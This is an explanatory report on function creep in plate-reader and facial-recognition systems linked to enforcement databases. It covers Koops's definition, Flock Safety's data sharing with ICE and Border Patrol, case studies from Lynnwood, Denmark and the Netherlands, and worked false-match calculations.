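# Function creep when AI security tools are linked to identification and enforcement databases

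## What is function creep, and how can it be told from ordinary reuse?

Function creep is the gradual expansion of a system beyond its original purpose without a decision on the whole change. For example, an American police department may lease a few dozen licence plate readers, cameras with software that records passing plates along with the time and place, to find stolen cars. The software compares each plate with a hotlist, a list of plates that trigger an alert. Many departments draw their hotlists from the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a database that the FBI maintains for police across the United States. In the settings of Flock Safety, which supplies such readers, "Stolen Vehicle" is one topic in a drop-down menu. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found that "Immigration Violator" is another, and only Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE),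 the federal agency that enforces immigration law inside the country, can put plates on that list. An administrator who selects it can change what the cameras are used for, because they then also alert the department's officers to vehicles that ICE is looking for. Flock says that each agency chooses its own alerts and can leave the immigration ones off, as Security Systems News reported in *Flock Safety defends local control as ICE reportedly uses ALPR data*.

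The menu works through data linkage, which means connecting records or systems so that software can match a result in one with the contents of another, or send it there. Linkage also matters beyond number plates, as in live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist of face images and triggers an alert when it finds a match. Adding a new category of person to the watchlist changes what the camera is used for, even though the camera itself stays the same. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) raises the same worry about the European Union's screening of airline booking records, where methods from one setting may "gradually and imperceptibly expand into new domains".

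Yet people reuse tools all the time, mostly without complaint. Police who lease plate readers to fight car theft also use them to look for missing children, and few residents would object. A useful definition of function creep has to distinguish such reuse from the immigration alert.

### Koops's definition

In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops wrote that hundreds of publications a year used the term, but nobody had yet written a paper about the concept itself. By his definition, a system that processes data undergoes function creep when there is an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" to what he calls its proper activity.

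A system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do, as opposed to what it can do. The digital-ethics course page *function creep* gives the example of a hammer, which can crush a skull but whose function is to hit nails. Convention determines a hammer's function, but somebody has to state the function of a database or a camera network, usually in a statute, a contract or a funding application, and it matters a good deal who does.

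"Imperceptibly" describes how the change happens. Koops notes that the word "creep" suggests slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness. Each step looks like a little more of the same. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article on small encroachments, explains that these steps add up in the United States because privacy law there bases the limits of surveillance on people's expectations, and people grow used to being watched. Every step that passes without protest therefore weakens the standard for judging the next one. Still, "imperceptibly" is slightly too strong if it means that nobody notices anything. Somebody ticks the box in the menu, but people tend to miss that the steps together amount to a different system.

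Koops uses "transformative" to describe this difference, a change of kind that looks like one of degree. Linking data often produces such a change. The American sociologist Gary Marx observed in *Techno-Fallacies of the Information Age* that single pieces of information about a person's behaviour may be innocuous, but that many pieces combined form something qualitatively new. For example, one record of a car at one junction reveals almost nothing, but a month of such records from many towns can show where the driver sleeps, works and worships.

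The change is contestable because it is transformative. People could reasonably dispute it, so somebody should have raised it for discussion. In a longer abstract of the article, Koops uses this point to distinguish function creep from innovation. Innovation may change a system just as deeply, but creep also causes concern because people have not acknowledged that the change needs debate. A contestable change isn't necessarily wrong, and people might debate it properly and still keep the new function. Koops treats "function creep" as a pejorative that speakers use to allege a hidden break and demand a discussion of it. On that account, the speaker should also offer some evidence of the break.

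Older definitions are looser. The Dutch collection *Function creep en privacy* (Prins, de Vries and colleagues, 2011) includes both adding new functions to a system and linking systems or data "originally intended for function A" to others with function B. This definition usefully makes linkage central. The collection also sensibly notes that a side effect can be foreseen. Governments knew that security measures after the attacks of 11 September 2001 would reduce citizens' privacy, and accepted this. But the definition contains no threshold, so taken literally it covers even a library that links its catalogue to its payroll.

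Marx prefers the term "surveillance creep" for the tendency of a once-restricted tactic to spread to "new uses, users and targets". The term is narrower than function creep because it concerns only the watching of people, but it usefully separates changes in use, users and targets. Marx quotes a police supervisor who described how methods for catching killers and kidnappers came to be used against drug users and sex workers. The tactic and its users stayed the same, and only the targets changed.

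### Systems that people build for reuse

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, a 2021 essay for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, Arif Kornweitz argues that the term "function creep" is misleading. Developers build face recognition and similar systems "to be repurposed", and the capacity to take on new functions is one of their core features. A company can use its entry-control software to track attendance or check whether workers wear masks. If such systems are meant to expand, Kornweitz reasons, calling the expansion creep presents the normal course of events as a lapse. It also flatters the people in charge by implying that they had the system under control until something slipped. And talk of a "proper" purpose hides the fact that somebody with power chose it, often without consulting the people whose data the system would process.

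Kornweitz's main example involves no technical change. The United Nations World Food Programme registers the biometric data of aid recipients in a database called SCOPE. When the programme announced a logistics partnership with Palantir, an American data-analytics company with ties to US intelligence, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government might suspect them of supplying data to American agencies. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data, but the workers were in danger whether or not it did.

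Others also see expansion as normal. In the same Dutch collection, the public administration scholar Michiel de Vries (2011) called function creep a structural phenomenon inherent in policy development. His chapter, *Hoe waarschijnlijk is function creep* ("How likely is function creep"), reasons that policy makers are always looking for new instruments and an existing one is readily available. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems including Flock's plate readers, likewise found that features enabling authoritarian practices recur regardless of the political regime.

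Kornweitz seems right about how common creep is. That is consistent with Koops's definition, which describes a kind of change without claiming that it is rare. The objection is a bigger problem for any reading that treats a system's proper activity as a fact about its technology. If a vendor sells a camera network for its capacity to take on new uses, only a record of what the buyer told the public can show where the proper uses end, because the technical specifications won't.

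Kornweitz's alternative also has a drawback. If creep is the "modus operandi of any algorithmic system", the word no longer distinguishes a stolen-car alert from an immigration alert. Researchers who probed a medical risk-scoring system showed that it rated Black patients healthier than equally sick white ones, and the essay counts even their work as a use of function creep. That work was reuse, but few people would want to stop it. The food programme is probably more clearly described as a case of harm from a linkage that people had reason to expect, but it does show that the consequences for a person can change before any data moves.

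### Four questions

The part of Koops's definition that remains after this objection concerns who set the purpose, who changed it, and whether anyone acknowledged the change. A council member or journalist can use documents to answer four questions about these decisions.

1. What was the stated purpose?
2. What changed: the data, the users, the purpose, or the consequences for the person?
3. Who decided on the change, and did they decide on all of it?
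4. Could the people affected have objected before it took effect?

Function creep has occurred when a system's use has changed substantially, nobody with authority over the system decided on the whole change, and the people affected had no real chance to object. A substantial change that a legislature openly debates and adopts is an expansion rather than function creep, though people may still have excellent reasons to oppose it.

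A change in just one respect can be enough for function creep. Marx describes cities that install red-light cameras for safety and come to depend on the fines, until revenue matters more to them than stopping drivers from running the lights. The purpose changes while the cameras, data and users stay the same. A longer retention period (the time an operator keeps a record before deleting it) changes only the data, but it can allow a device meant to spot a car today to also show where the car has been.

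The questions overlap with purpose limitation, a legal rule that bars an organisation from using data collected for one stated purpose for an incompatible one. *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles* (2025) explains that European data protection authorities judge compatibility from all the circumstances, including the relation between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, people's reasonable expectations, the sensitivity of the data and the risks of the new use. These factors cover what changed in more detail than the list above, but they are less help in establishing who decided, because a new use might be judged compatible even if nobody chose it.

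A formal decision does not always settle whether a new use is function creep. In San Diego, the police wrote the policies for their own access to video from street-light "environmental sensors", as a commentary in Voice of San Diego complained. The Dutch system SyRI, which linked government records to flag possible welfare fraud, had a much stronger formal basis. Several public bodies agreed to exchange data in 2003, and legislation later let more of them take part. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts that the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, both objected that the proposals hardly limited the personal data the system could use. The government largely ignored them, and parliament adopted the law without debate, so it is doubtful that its members had weighed the whole change.

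### Three cases

Lynnwood, a city in Washington state, is a clear case. Its council voted 6-0 to lease 25 Flock cameras for a stated purpose, combating rising motor vehicle theft, according to the Lynnwood Times' *Automatic License Plate Recognition cameras coming to Lynnwood*. A state auto-theft grant of $132,700 covered most of the $171,153.50 cost. The cameras went live on 29 June 2025. Two days later, city staff learned that police agencies around the country appeared to have access to the data. On 8 July, according to the Lynnwood Times, they traced the cause to a nationwide search feature. Enabling it lets a department search plate records from outside its state, but it had also automatically given every participating agency access to Lynnwood's records. The Daily Herald's *Records* reported that other departments in the surrounding county had enabled the feature without realising that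 it shared their data in this way.

So the users had changed, from one police department to a national network. Whether the purpose also changed is a little less certain. Citing a University of Washington study, the KIRO 7 report *Lynnwood votes to end contract with Flock license plate reader cameras* listed US Border Patrol among the agencies that had gained access without permission, while the Lynnwood Times wrote only that the study suggested possible access for immigration purposes. It was function creep in either case, because the council had approved the cameras to fight car theft, and residents could not object to an arrangement that the city's own staff discovered after the fact. The city disabled the feature and in October switched off the cameras. The City of Lynnwood's *Flock Safety Technology* page described the shutdown as a precaution, "not due to misuse". The council later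 voted unanimously to cancel the contract. The city's early results showed that car thefts had dropped 58.7% over four months. That is thin evidence from one city, but a system can serve its original purpose well and still be subject to function creep.

Checking plates from such cameras against the FBI's list of stolen vehicles is clearly not function creep. Flock Safety (2023) advertises this link to the national database as the way its hotlist works. A council that leases the readers to recover stolen cars has chosen this use, and residents who dislike it can object before the vote. Anyone who judged by data linkage alone would still have to be suspicious of it, because it joins a local system to a federal one.

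The Danish police DNA database is harder to judge. When it opened in 2000, the law allowed police to register only people charged with a limited set of serious crimes, such as homicide, sexual assault and arson. Bøge and Lauritsen's *Reassembling surveillance creep* traces how it expanded to burglary. In autumn 2000, police on the island of Bornholm, who were facing what they called an epidemic of burglaries, noticed a gap in the rules. They could not register a burglar, but they could store unidentified DNA from any crime scene. A new laboratory technique could extract a profile from saliva on a cigarette butt or bottle, so they began collecting both. When they later charged someone with burglary, they took a blood sample and compared it with the stored traces. One early suspect matched four traces and eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft. Most police districts copied the method.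 By 2004 the database held more unidentified profiles from burglaries than profiles of all other types combined, and in 2005 parliament extended registration to burglars and most others charged with offences that carried prison sentences.

The four questions suggest splitting the database's history in two. From 2000 to 2005 it crept, because a local force used a loophole to change the main use of a national system, and six years of political debate before the database opened had never mentioned burglary. In 2005 legislators, who were entitled to make the decision, expanded it, although by then most of the country's police had already adopted the practice they were voting on. There is also a fair argument that nothing crept. The police stayed within the law, the users were the same, the aim was still to solve crime, the Bornholm success was public knowledge by early 2001, and elected legislators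 approved the result. Bøge and Lauritsen use "creep" neutrally, for any case in which a technology both spreads and changes in this way, and do not assume that it is bad.

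## How does linking a camera to a database make it an identification tool?

A camera that isn't linked to a database records that a car or a person passed by. A viewer might recognise a neighbour in the footage, but software can only put a name to a plate or a face by comparing it with existing records. The choice of records therefore largely determines what the camera is used for.

### From capture to action

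Suppose a car passes a licence plate reader at 8.14 on a Tuesday morning. The camera photographs the car, and software finds the plate and converts its characters into text. The system stores the text with the time and place, and checks whether it matches a plate on a hotlist. A misread character, such as a B read as an 8, can cause a false match, which wrongly attributes two images or plates to the same person or vehicle. If the plate is on the list, the system alerts an officer, who may stop the car. If it isn't, the record stays in storage, where an officer can search for it later.

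A camera's picture leaves out most of what the police want to know. Linking the camera to the vehicle register adds the name and address of the car's registered keeper. Immigration files can add that person's legal status, and number-plate readers in other towns add the car's travel history. Each link also gives officers more ways to act. If they know only that a car is stolen, they can recover it, but if they know that its keeper has overstayed a visa and where the keeper lives, they can go to the house.

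Faces need an extra step because they have no characters to read. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the steps. Software finds the face in the picture, aligns it and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. It then compares two embeddings and calculates a similarity score. A score above a threshold counts as a match. The system's owner sets the threshold, which determines how alike two faces must be.

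The same embedding can be used in two ways. In a one-to-one comparison, the software checks whether a face matches the one record that a person claims as their own, as at an airport passport gate. In a one-to-many search, it compares the face with every image in a stored set, called a gallery, to find out who the person may be. Unlike people at a passport gate, those whose faces are searched this way may not have said who they are, and may not know that anyone is searching.

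The search result depends on what information the gallery's owner has attached to the pictures. In Grother's illustration, one stored face leads to a LinkedIn profile and another to a name, an airport, a date and a flight number. A third has only a note that somebody saw this unknown person in London on 7 July 2005. Matching a new image to that face would be person re-identification, finding the same person again in other footage, with or without knowing their name.

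In the last step, a result reaches an officer. The system's owner can set it to return only candidates whose scores exceed the threshold, or to return a fixed number of candidates, such as eight, however low their scores, and leave the choice to a human reviewer. If the person being searched for isn't in the gallery, the second setting still returns eight candidates, all of them wrong.

A false match harms different people depending on how the search began. If detectives search with a still from a crime scene, it harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. If an officer photographs a person in the street and searches immediately, it harms the person photographed.

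### Five forms of linkage

In the simplest kind of link, an agency sends a list to the cameras. The camera operator can see which lists it has accepted and switch them off, as Flock's customers can with the immigration alert. But the agency that compiles a list decides who goes on it, and may add a new category of people without the operator noticing.

An officer can also search stored records. This requires no list and no suspicion at the time of capture, as long as the record has not yet been deleted. The owner of the records can review these searches in an audit log, which shows who searched, when, and the reason the officer typed, though a vague reason makes the log less informative. The owner can stop the searches by withdrawing access or deleting records sooner.

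A federated search sends one query to many owners' systems at once. Each owner keeps its own data and can, in principle, leave the network. But the city of Lynnwood had to discover that it had joined before it could leave. An owner who leaves removes only its own cameras, and the other records stay searchable. Probably no single council can see how much of a driver's route the whole network reveals.

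Agencies give up more control when they copy their records in bulk to a central platform. The platform's operator decides who may search the records and for what, and the original agency sees those searches only if the operator shows them. The agency can stop sending new records but may have no practical way to retrieve the old ones. National police systems tend towards this model. The *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, describes the Police National Database as an intelligence system for sharing information across police forces and law enforcement agencies.

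Finally, the link can be a person. An officer with access runs a search for a colleague at an agency without it and passes on the result by telephone. There is no connection to switch off, and the audit log records a local search by a local officer. The owner can detect the new use only by checking whether the stated reason was true, and only the officer's superiors are well placed to stop it. This kind of link is therefore the hardest to control by technical means, and it may remain even after a council has disabled every outside connection.

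### A new function without a new camera

A Dutch case shows how an agreement between two agencies can change what existing cameras do. In *Mobility, control and technology in border areas*, Dekkers (2019) studied Amigo-boras, a camera system near the Belgian and German borders. The Royal Netherlands Marechaussee, a military police force that guards the border, introduced it in August 2012 to choose vehicles for immigration checks. The minister responsible told parliament that there would be "no automated connection to databases", except in emergencies or for grave breaches of the law.

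The officers who used the system had a low opinion of it because its risk profiles mostly amounted to the country on the number plate, which they could see for themselves. They wanted a link to criminal records instead. "You can hook it up to anything", one of them said. By April 2013 the force was testing such a link, and on 28 January 2016 it signed an agreement with the police that allowed it to use the cameras to look for vehicles connected with trafficking in people, drugs and weapons. One interviewee also listed money laundering, stolen vehicles, missing persons and requests for a DNA sample. The parties deliberately left a fixed list of uses out of the agreement so that they could add more without signing a new one.

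Officials argued that nothing had changed, because the law gave officers the same powers as before. Dekkers disagrees, and makes the stronger argument. Officers had always been allowed to act on a drug offence they came across during an immigration check, but not to stop a car to look for one. The linked cameras are used to look for such offences. The minister told parliament about the agreement, but parliament never changed the law, and because the list was open-ended, nobody could have decided on the whole change in advance. Street officers couldn't add data themselves, because the force controlled the system centrally. Two interviewees said that the promoters had planned wider use from the start, but had chosen a narrow purpose at first because parliament would approve it more easily.

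### How many false matches to expect

A face search produces more false matches as images are added to its database. Grother gives the standard calculation. If the database holds *N* images and a single comparison has a false match rate of *f*, a search for someone who isn't in the database produces *N* × *f* false matches on average. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, because the search returns nobody only if all *N* comparisons are correct.

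A false match rate of one in a million, which Apple claims for unlocking a phone with Face ID, is reassuring for a phone because it makes few comparisons. The same rate is less reassuring when a face is searched against a large database, because each additional face in the database is another chance of a false match.

| Images in the gallery | Average false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
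|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 12 million | 12 | over 99.99% |
| 1.2 billion | 1,200 | practically certain |

The last row is realistic. Mobile Fortify, the face-scanning app used by US immigration agents, draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). A given search may not cover all of them.

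The calculation is simplified: it assumes that the threshold stays fixed as the gallery grows and that comparisons are independent. In practice, owners usually raise the threshold for a larger gallery, and some algorithms keep the number of false results per search roughly constant regardless of gallery size. Comparisons are also not fully independent, because large galleries hold several photographs of the same person, so a lookalike may produce five false matches or none. This clustering leaves the average number of false matches unchanged but lowers the chance of getting at least one. Most systems show only the top few results, so an officer would not see 1,200 faces.

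The number of people a system scans matters as much as the size of its gallery. Grother imagines a casino that compares 10,000 visitors a day with a list of 500 known cheats. With a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, the casino can expect five false alerts a day. If no cheat visits, every alert is false. The same problem affects the European Union's screening of airline passengers. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* cites an estimate that this screening wrongly flags 500,000 passengers a year, assuming it is 99.9% accurate. Because terrorists are so rare, nearly all the passengers flagged are innocent.

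### What a higher threshold costs

Raising the threshold reduces false matches, but it also makes the software miss more people who are in the gallery. Britain's National Physical Laboratory measured this trade-off for the Cognitec software then used by the Police National Database (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). It searched a gallery of about 180,000 images using photographs of 401 volunteers. Some searches were for people in the gallery, and others were for people whose pictures the testers had left out. This report adds the last column of the table below, which converts the false results into a rate per comparison using the formula above.

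| Threshold | People in the gallery whom the search found | Searches for absent people that returned somebody | Implied false match rate per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | none observed |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | about 1 in 90 million |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | about 1 in 6.6 million |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | about 1 in 1.3 million |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | about 1 in 460,000 |

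The illustrative rate of one in a million falls between the rates at the two lowest thresholds, so it is plausible for this software at a lenient setting. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 would remove all 326 false results in 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the database, but it would increase misses from two to 81 in 1,000 searches for people who are. A detective with a murder to solve and a team to check every lead might reasonably prefer the lower threshold, but an officer about to detain somebody on the spot should not.

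Newer software does far better. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), an algorithm intended for a newer Home Office service made no mistakes on the same volunteers at any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale. Above that range it began to miss people, 5% of them at 7727. The absence of false matches rests on 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database. When a test produces no errors, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate at three divided by the number of trials, which here is about one false result in 1,300 searches of 180,000 images. At the same threshold, that rate would still allow about five false matches per search of 1.2 billion images.

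NIST's tests use larger galleries. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by Neurotechnology, which takes part in the tests, explains that NIST sets the threshold so that no more than 0.3% of searches for people who aren't in the gallery return a match. In a gallery of 12 million mugshots, that is about one false match in four billion comparisons. At that rate, a search of 1.2 billion images would return an average of 0.3 false matches. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that Idemia's software matched 99.88% of faces in the 12-million mugshot test in early 2023. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first in all of NIST's mugshot identification tests and had made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry in a test that compares visa photographs with photographs taken at the border. The figure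 of 1,200 false matches is therefore much too pessimistic for the best software and good photographs.

The British volunteers' photographs were sharp and mostly face-on, conditions that street searches often lack. Grother shows that very small images, 32 pixels by 24, can produce high similarity scores between different people, so a distant face on a security camera may cause false matches as well as missed ones.

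False match rates also differ between groups. With one 2023 algorithm at a single threshold, the rate was about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. The make-up of the gallery can increase or offset these differences. In another of Grother's worked examples, a gallery holds 20,000 people from a group with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from a group with a rate of 1 in 10 million. If each group accounts for 1,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery, there are about 200 false matches in the smaller group and eight in the larger one.

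A tested threshold protects people only if the police use it with the software it was tested on. Essex Police said it would set its live facial recognition at 0.6 or above to treat groups equally. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from a test of another company's algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Different algorithms score on different scales, so the number means little outside its own test. The software version also matters, and the Police National Database ran version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Some systems also let an investigator lower the threshold and search again. Grother describes how a user of Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police,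 can find nothing at a threshold of 45, then get two leads by lowering it to 42.

Human review catches some of these mistakes. European law requires a person to check every automated hit on airline passengers before the screening unit passes it on. But people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when they are tired, untrained or in a hurry, and good software now outperforms them. Reviewers therefore help most when they bring in other evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time. Police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after face searches pointed to them, even though people were responsible for judging the results in both systems.

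### When the match is right and the record is wrong

Changing the match threshold cannot correct an error in the linked record. Suppose the police return a stolen car to its owner, but nobody takes the plate off the hotlist. The next camera reads the plate correctly, the software matches it to the list, and officers stop the owner as a car thief. The same can happen after a prompt correction if the cameras use yesterday's copy of the list. A bulk copy of immigration records carries a similar risk for anyone whose visa was renewed after the copy was made. A correct record can also mislead, because the plate is linked to the registered keeper, who may have lent the car to a friend.

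Face galleries have their own defects. Grother reports that NIST found the same person under two identities in its mugshot data. In an accuracy test, this error makes a correct match look like a false one. An officer searching such a gallery may retrieve only one of the two records and miss the other, which might show that a court dismissed the charge.

Fraud can also attach the wrong name to a good match. Some countries let passport applicants submit their own photographs, so two people can blend their faces into one picture, which one of them uses to get a genuine passport. The other can then travel on that passport because the software correctly finds a strong resemblance to the picture on file.

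Old photographs mostly cause missed matches. In a NIST test with a gallery of 1.6 million, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI failed to find 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored pictures were taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. If an agency lowers the match threshold to find such people, it also accepts more false matches for everyone else in the gallery.

Linking cameras to a database makes wrong records harder to correct, because a correction has to reach every copy. A driver stopped over an outdated stolen-car entry may have to find out whether the mistake was made by the police force that reported the theft, the agency that compiled the hotlist or the company that loaded it onto the cameras. The officer may not be able to tell, since the alert looks the same in each case.

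## How did licence plate readers come to serve immigration enforcement?

ICE was already searching licence plate records in early 2019, when Flock Safety was two years old. More than 9,000 ICE officers could use the commercial database Vigilant under a $6.1 million contract, according to Common Dreams (2019). They could search over 5 billion location records from private businesses, such as insurance companies and car parks, and could gain access to another 1.5 billion from police. More than 80 local law enforcement agencies in over a dozen states had agreed to share their plate records with ICE. Emails also showed that local police were informally passing on drivers' details, in breach of local law and ICE's own policies.

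Local limits on cooperation with ICE did not always prevent the agency from accessing plate data. Westchester County, north of New York City, officially limited its cooperation in 2018. By early 2022, ICE agents had direct access to the county's plate database, which held records from more than 20 cities, according to a Latin Times summary of a Guardian investigation. The county police alone recorded 16.2 million plate scans in one week of January 2023.

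ICE's use of Flock's cameras, which came to light in 2025, had precedents. In *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2025) wrote that the news shouldn't have surprised anyone. Unlike in the earlier cases, the cameras belonged to thousands of towns, many of which had bought them to catch car thieves.

### A national network of local cameras

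Automatic plate reading began in Britain in the mid-1970s to help terrorism investigations, according to *What We Know*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center (Seets, 2026). Flock, which started in 2017, pitched its cameras to gated communities and then to police departments, according to Techdirt, a technology blog that is very critical of the company. Flock advertised the cameras for finding people such as car thieves and wanted felons.

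Flock's cameras are cheap, run on solar power and connect wirelessly. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, describes how their records are shared. Each customer's cameras form a "network", and the customer can keep its records private or share them with named agencies, agencies within a certain distance, the whole state or the whole country. Flock stores all customers' records in one central database, so a customer can share them by changing its settings, without new equipment.

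Officers can search the database without a full plate number, using a car's make and colour, or a roof rack, bumper sticker or broken window. The software can reportedly also list the vehicles that visited a particular place and pick out vehicles that often appear near one another. Private customers can pass their records to police automatically, as the hardware chains Home Depot and Lowe's do. Police in Yakima, Washington, had access to cameras at 92 Lowe's stores, some in other states.

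The best independent figure for the network's size is from Seets, who used the volunteer-maintained OpenStreetMap to count more than 100,000 Flock plate readers in November 2026. Flock claimed over 120,000 in Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). Both may be right, since volunteers probably miss some cameras, especially on private land. A nationwide search in May 2025 covered more than 83,000 cameras, according to a letter to Flock from two House Democrats, Garcia and Krishnamoorthi (2025). If that was nearly the whole network at the time, it grew by almost half in 15 months, based on Flock's figure.

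Flock says it has more than 12,000 customers in 49 states, including neighbourhoods and businesses, according to Have I Been Flocked (2026), a website that collects the system's search logs. SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* reports that more than 5,000 of those customers are law enforcement agencies. A town that opts into national sharing therefore opens its records to officers in thousands of places whose laws and priorities may differ from its own.

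### Searches that local officers made for ICE

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police were using this network on ICE's behalf. Its evidence was a search log that police in Danville, Illinois, had released in response to a public records request. According to the magazine Reason, the log contained more than 4,000 searches that state and local police had made for immigration-related reasons between 1 June 2024 and 5 May 2025.

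One small city's log could reveal so much because Flock gives each customer a monthly log, the Network Audit, of the searches that outside agencies have run on its cameras. When an officer in Florida searches the whole country for a car, the search includes Danville's cameras, so it appears in Danville's audit even if the car has never been to Illinois. Nobody can add up several cities' audits to get a total, because the same search may appear in all of them.

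Four thousand searches over 11 months is about a dozen a day nationwide, which is few compared with the million or more investigations that Flock estimates it assisted in 2025. But the count includes only searches where officers typed a recognisable immigration-related reason, and an officer helping ICE could have typed "investigation" instead. The count could also include searches that were not for immigration enforcement, because immigration agencies investigate crimes such as trafficking too.

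Other records show how the requests reached local police. According to the ACLU of South Dakota, many of the searches were for ICE, including its Enforcement and Removal Operations division, which arrests and deports people, and emails from Oregon police departments document informal help. In June 2025, agents from Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the branch of ICE that mainly investigates crime, and from other agencies emailed police mailing lists in Washington state to ask for Flock searches, and officers from several departments ran them. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights, which cites a local blog for this episode, also found log entries such as "HSI assist" in the city of Kent. These entries could refer to criminal investigations or immigration enforcement. HSI has traditionally pursued drug trafficking and child exploitation, but since January 2025 it has reportedly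 diverted its entire investigations division, about 90% of its staff, to deportation work.

The researchers' clearest example is from Yakima County. On 23 May 2025 someone at the sheriff's office ran two searches of roughly the previous day's records and gave the reason as "ICE". The searches covered 89 networks and appeared in the audits of at least ten other agencies, whose only involvement was sharing their records with the sheriff's office. A Washington law bars local police from spending resources on civil immigration enforcement, and the researchers concluded that the sheriff's office had almost certainly broken it.

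The number of arrests that resulted from such searches is unknown, because Flock's audits record what an officer searched for but not the results. The researchers say that ICE often cites plate data in its records as a means of identifying and locating people. The best evidence of arrests, though, concerns a different system, the Driver and Plate Search run by Washington's Department of Licensing. A search by full or partial plate returns the registered owner, and a search by address returns everyone living there who has a driving licence. In July 2025, a reporter for the television station King 5 discovered that ICE and other federal agencies had searched the system thousands of times, and that immigration arrests had followed. The department later suspended 14 federal agencies' access.

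Agents can look up a car's owner in the state register and use the cameras to see where the car has been. Marcos (2026), in *Stopping the DMV-to-DHS Data Pipeline*, a follow-up from the same university centre, examines how driver and vehicle data reach immigration agencies and describes traffic stops as increasingly frequent, visible and violent. Brown (2026), in *Cameras Built to Catch Criminals Are Helping ICE Hunt Immigrants*, reports on the use of plate cameras to identify people for deportation and describes civil rights concerns in Washington, D.C.

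### Border Patrol's direct access

Unlike ICE, Border Patrol, which is part of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), had its own Flock login for part of 2025. That August, a Colorado news outlet discovered that CBP had been searching the cameras of Flock customers who had not meant to share anything with federal authorities. Flock responded that it had run a pilot programme, which it had not previously disclosed. CBP had no contract with the company, but it had sent sharing requests to many local agencies, and many had accepted.

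To test this explanation, the University of Washington researchers asked 48 law enforcement agencies in the state for their audits and sharing settings, and by October 2025 they had reviewed documents from 35 of them. As Flock had described, at least eight had apparently turned on direct sharing with Border Patrol at some point that year: the Benton County sheriff's office and the police in Arlington, Auburn, Lakewood, Richland, Sunnyside, Wenatchee and Yakima.

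But the researchers also found Border Patrol searches in the audits of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorised them. In Renton and Prosser, the list of organisations with access included no federal or out-of-state organisations. From May to August, dozens of Border Patrol users ran thousands of searches that covered cameras in Washington. Some gave reasons that suggest criminal cases, such as "narcotics trafficking" or "money laundering", while others entered only "immigration" or "targeting".

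There are two possible explanations for this access. The departments may have enabled National Lookup, Flock's nationwide search feature, without realising that "nationwide" included a federal agency, as reportedly happened in Syracuse, New York. Or Flock may have given Border Patrol access to the whole system, as 404 Media concluded after comparing the number of cameras the agency could search with the number in the national network. The documents from Washington do not show which departments had enabled National Lookup, so it is unclear which explanation is correct. Either way it was function creep, because police departments that had agreed to share data with other police unknowingly shared it with an immigration agency too, or Flock gave the agency access without any customer deciding to allow it.

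Administrators could hardly have worked this out from the records Flock gave them. Renton's sharing report listed 91 organisations whose cameras its officers could search, but its audit recorded searches across as many as 6,511 networks. Yakima had two sharing reports dated 19 May 2025. According to the more detailed one, sharing with Border Patrol began at 6.03 that evening, but the other did not list Border Patrol.

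Lynnwood's council leased its cameras to fight car theft, but within weeks of the cameras going live, the city's plate records were open to new users and to searches for a new purpose. The university's researchers reviewed a Lynnwood audit covering July to mid-August 2025 and found searches by other police agencies for immigration-related reasons. They found no Border Patrol searches in that audit, although KIRO 7 cited their study when it listed Border Patrol among the agencies with unauthorised access to the city's cameras.

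The Olympia and Mount Vernon police departments and the Kittitas County sheriff's office were the only three agencies with complete records whose audits showed neither kind of search. The researchers attribute this to a policy of sharing only within Washington state. That explanation fits the two police departments, which each had seven months of clean audits, better than it fits Kittitas. The study's own table records out-of-state sharing there, and the researchers had only one month of its audits. Virginia has had similar problems. Its State Crime Commission found nine agencies still sharing plate data with federal agencies despite a new state law, according to Noticiero Móvil's *Police Surveillance in Reno*.

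Flock admitted that it had "communicated poorly" and had unintentionally given out inaccurate information. It put federal users into a separate category so that customers could recognise them, and removed them from statewide and nationwide searches. These changes stopped Border Patrol from searching the data of departments it had never contacted, but did not stop local officers from searching on an agency's behalf.

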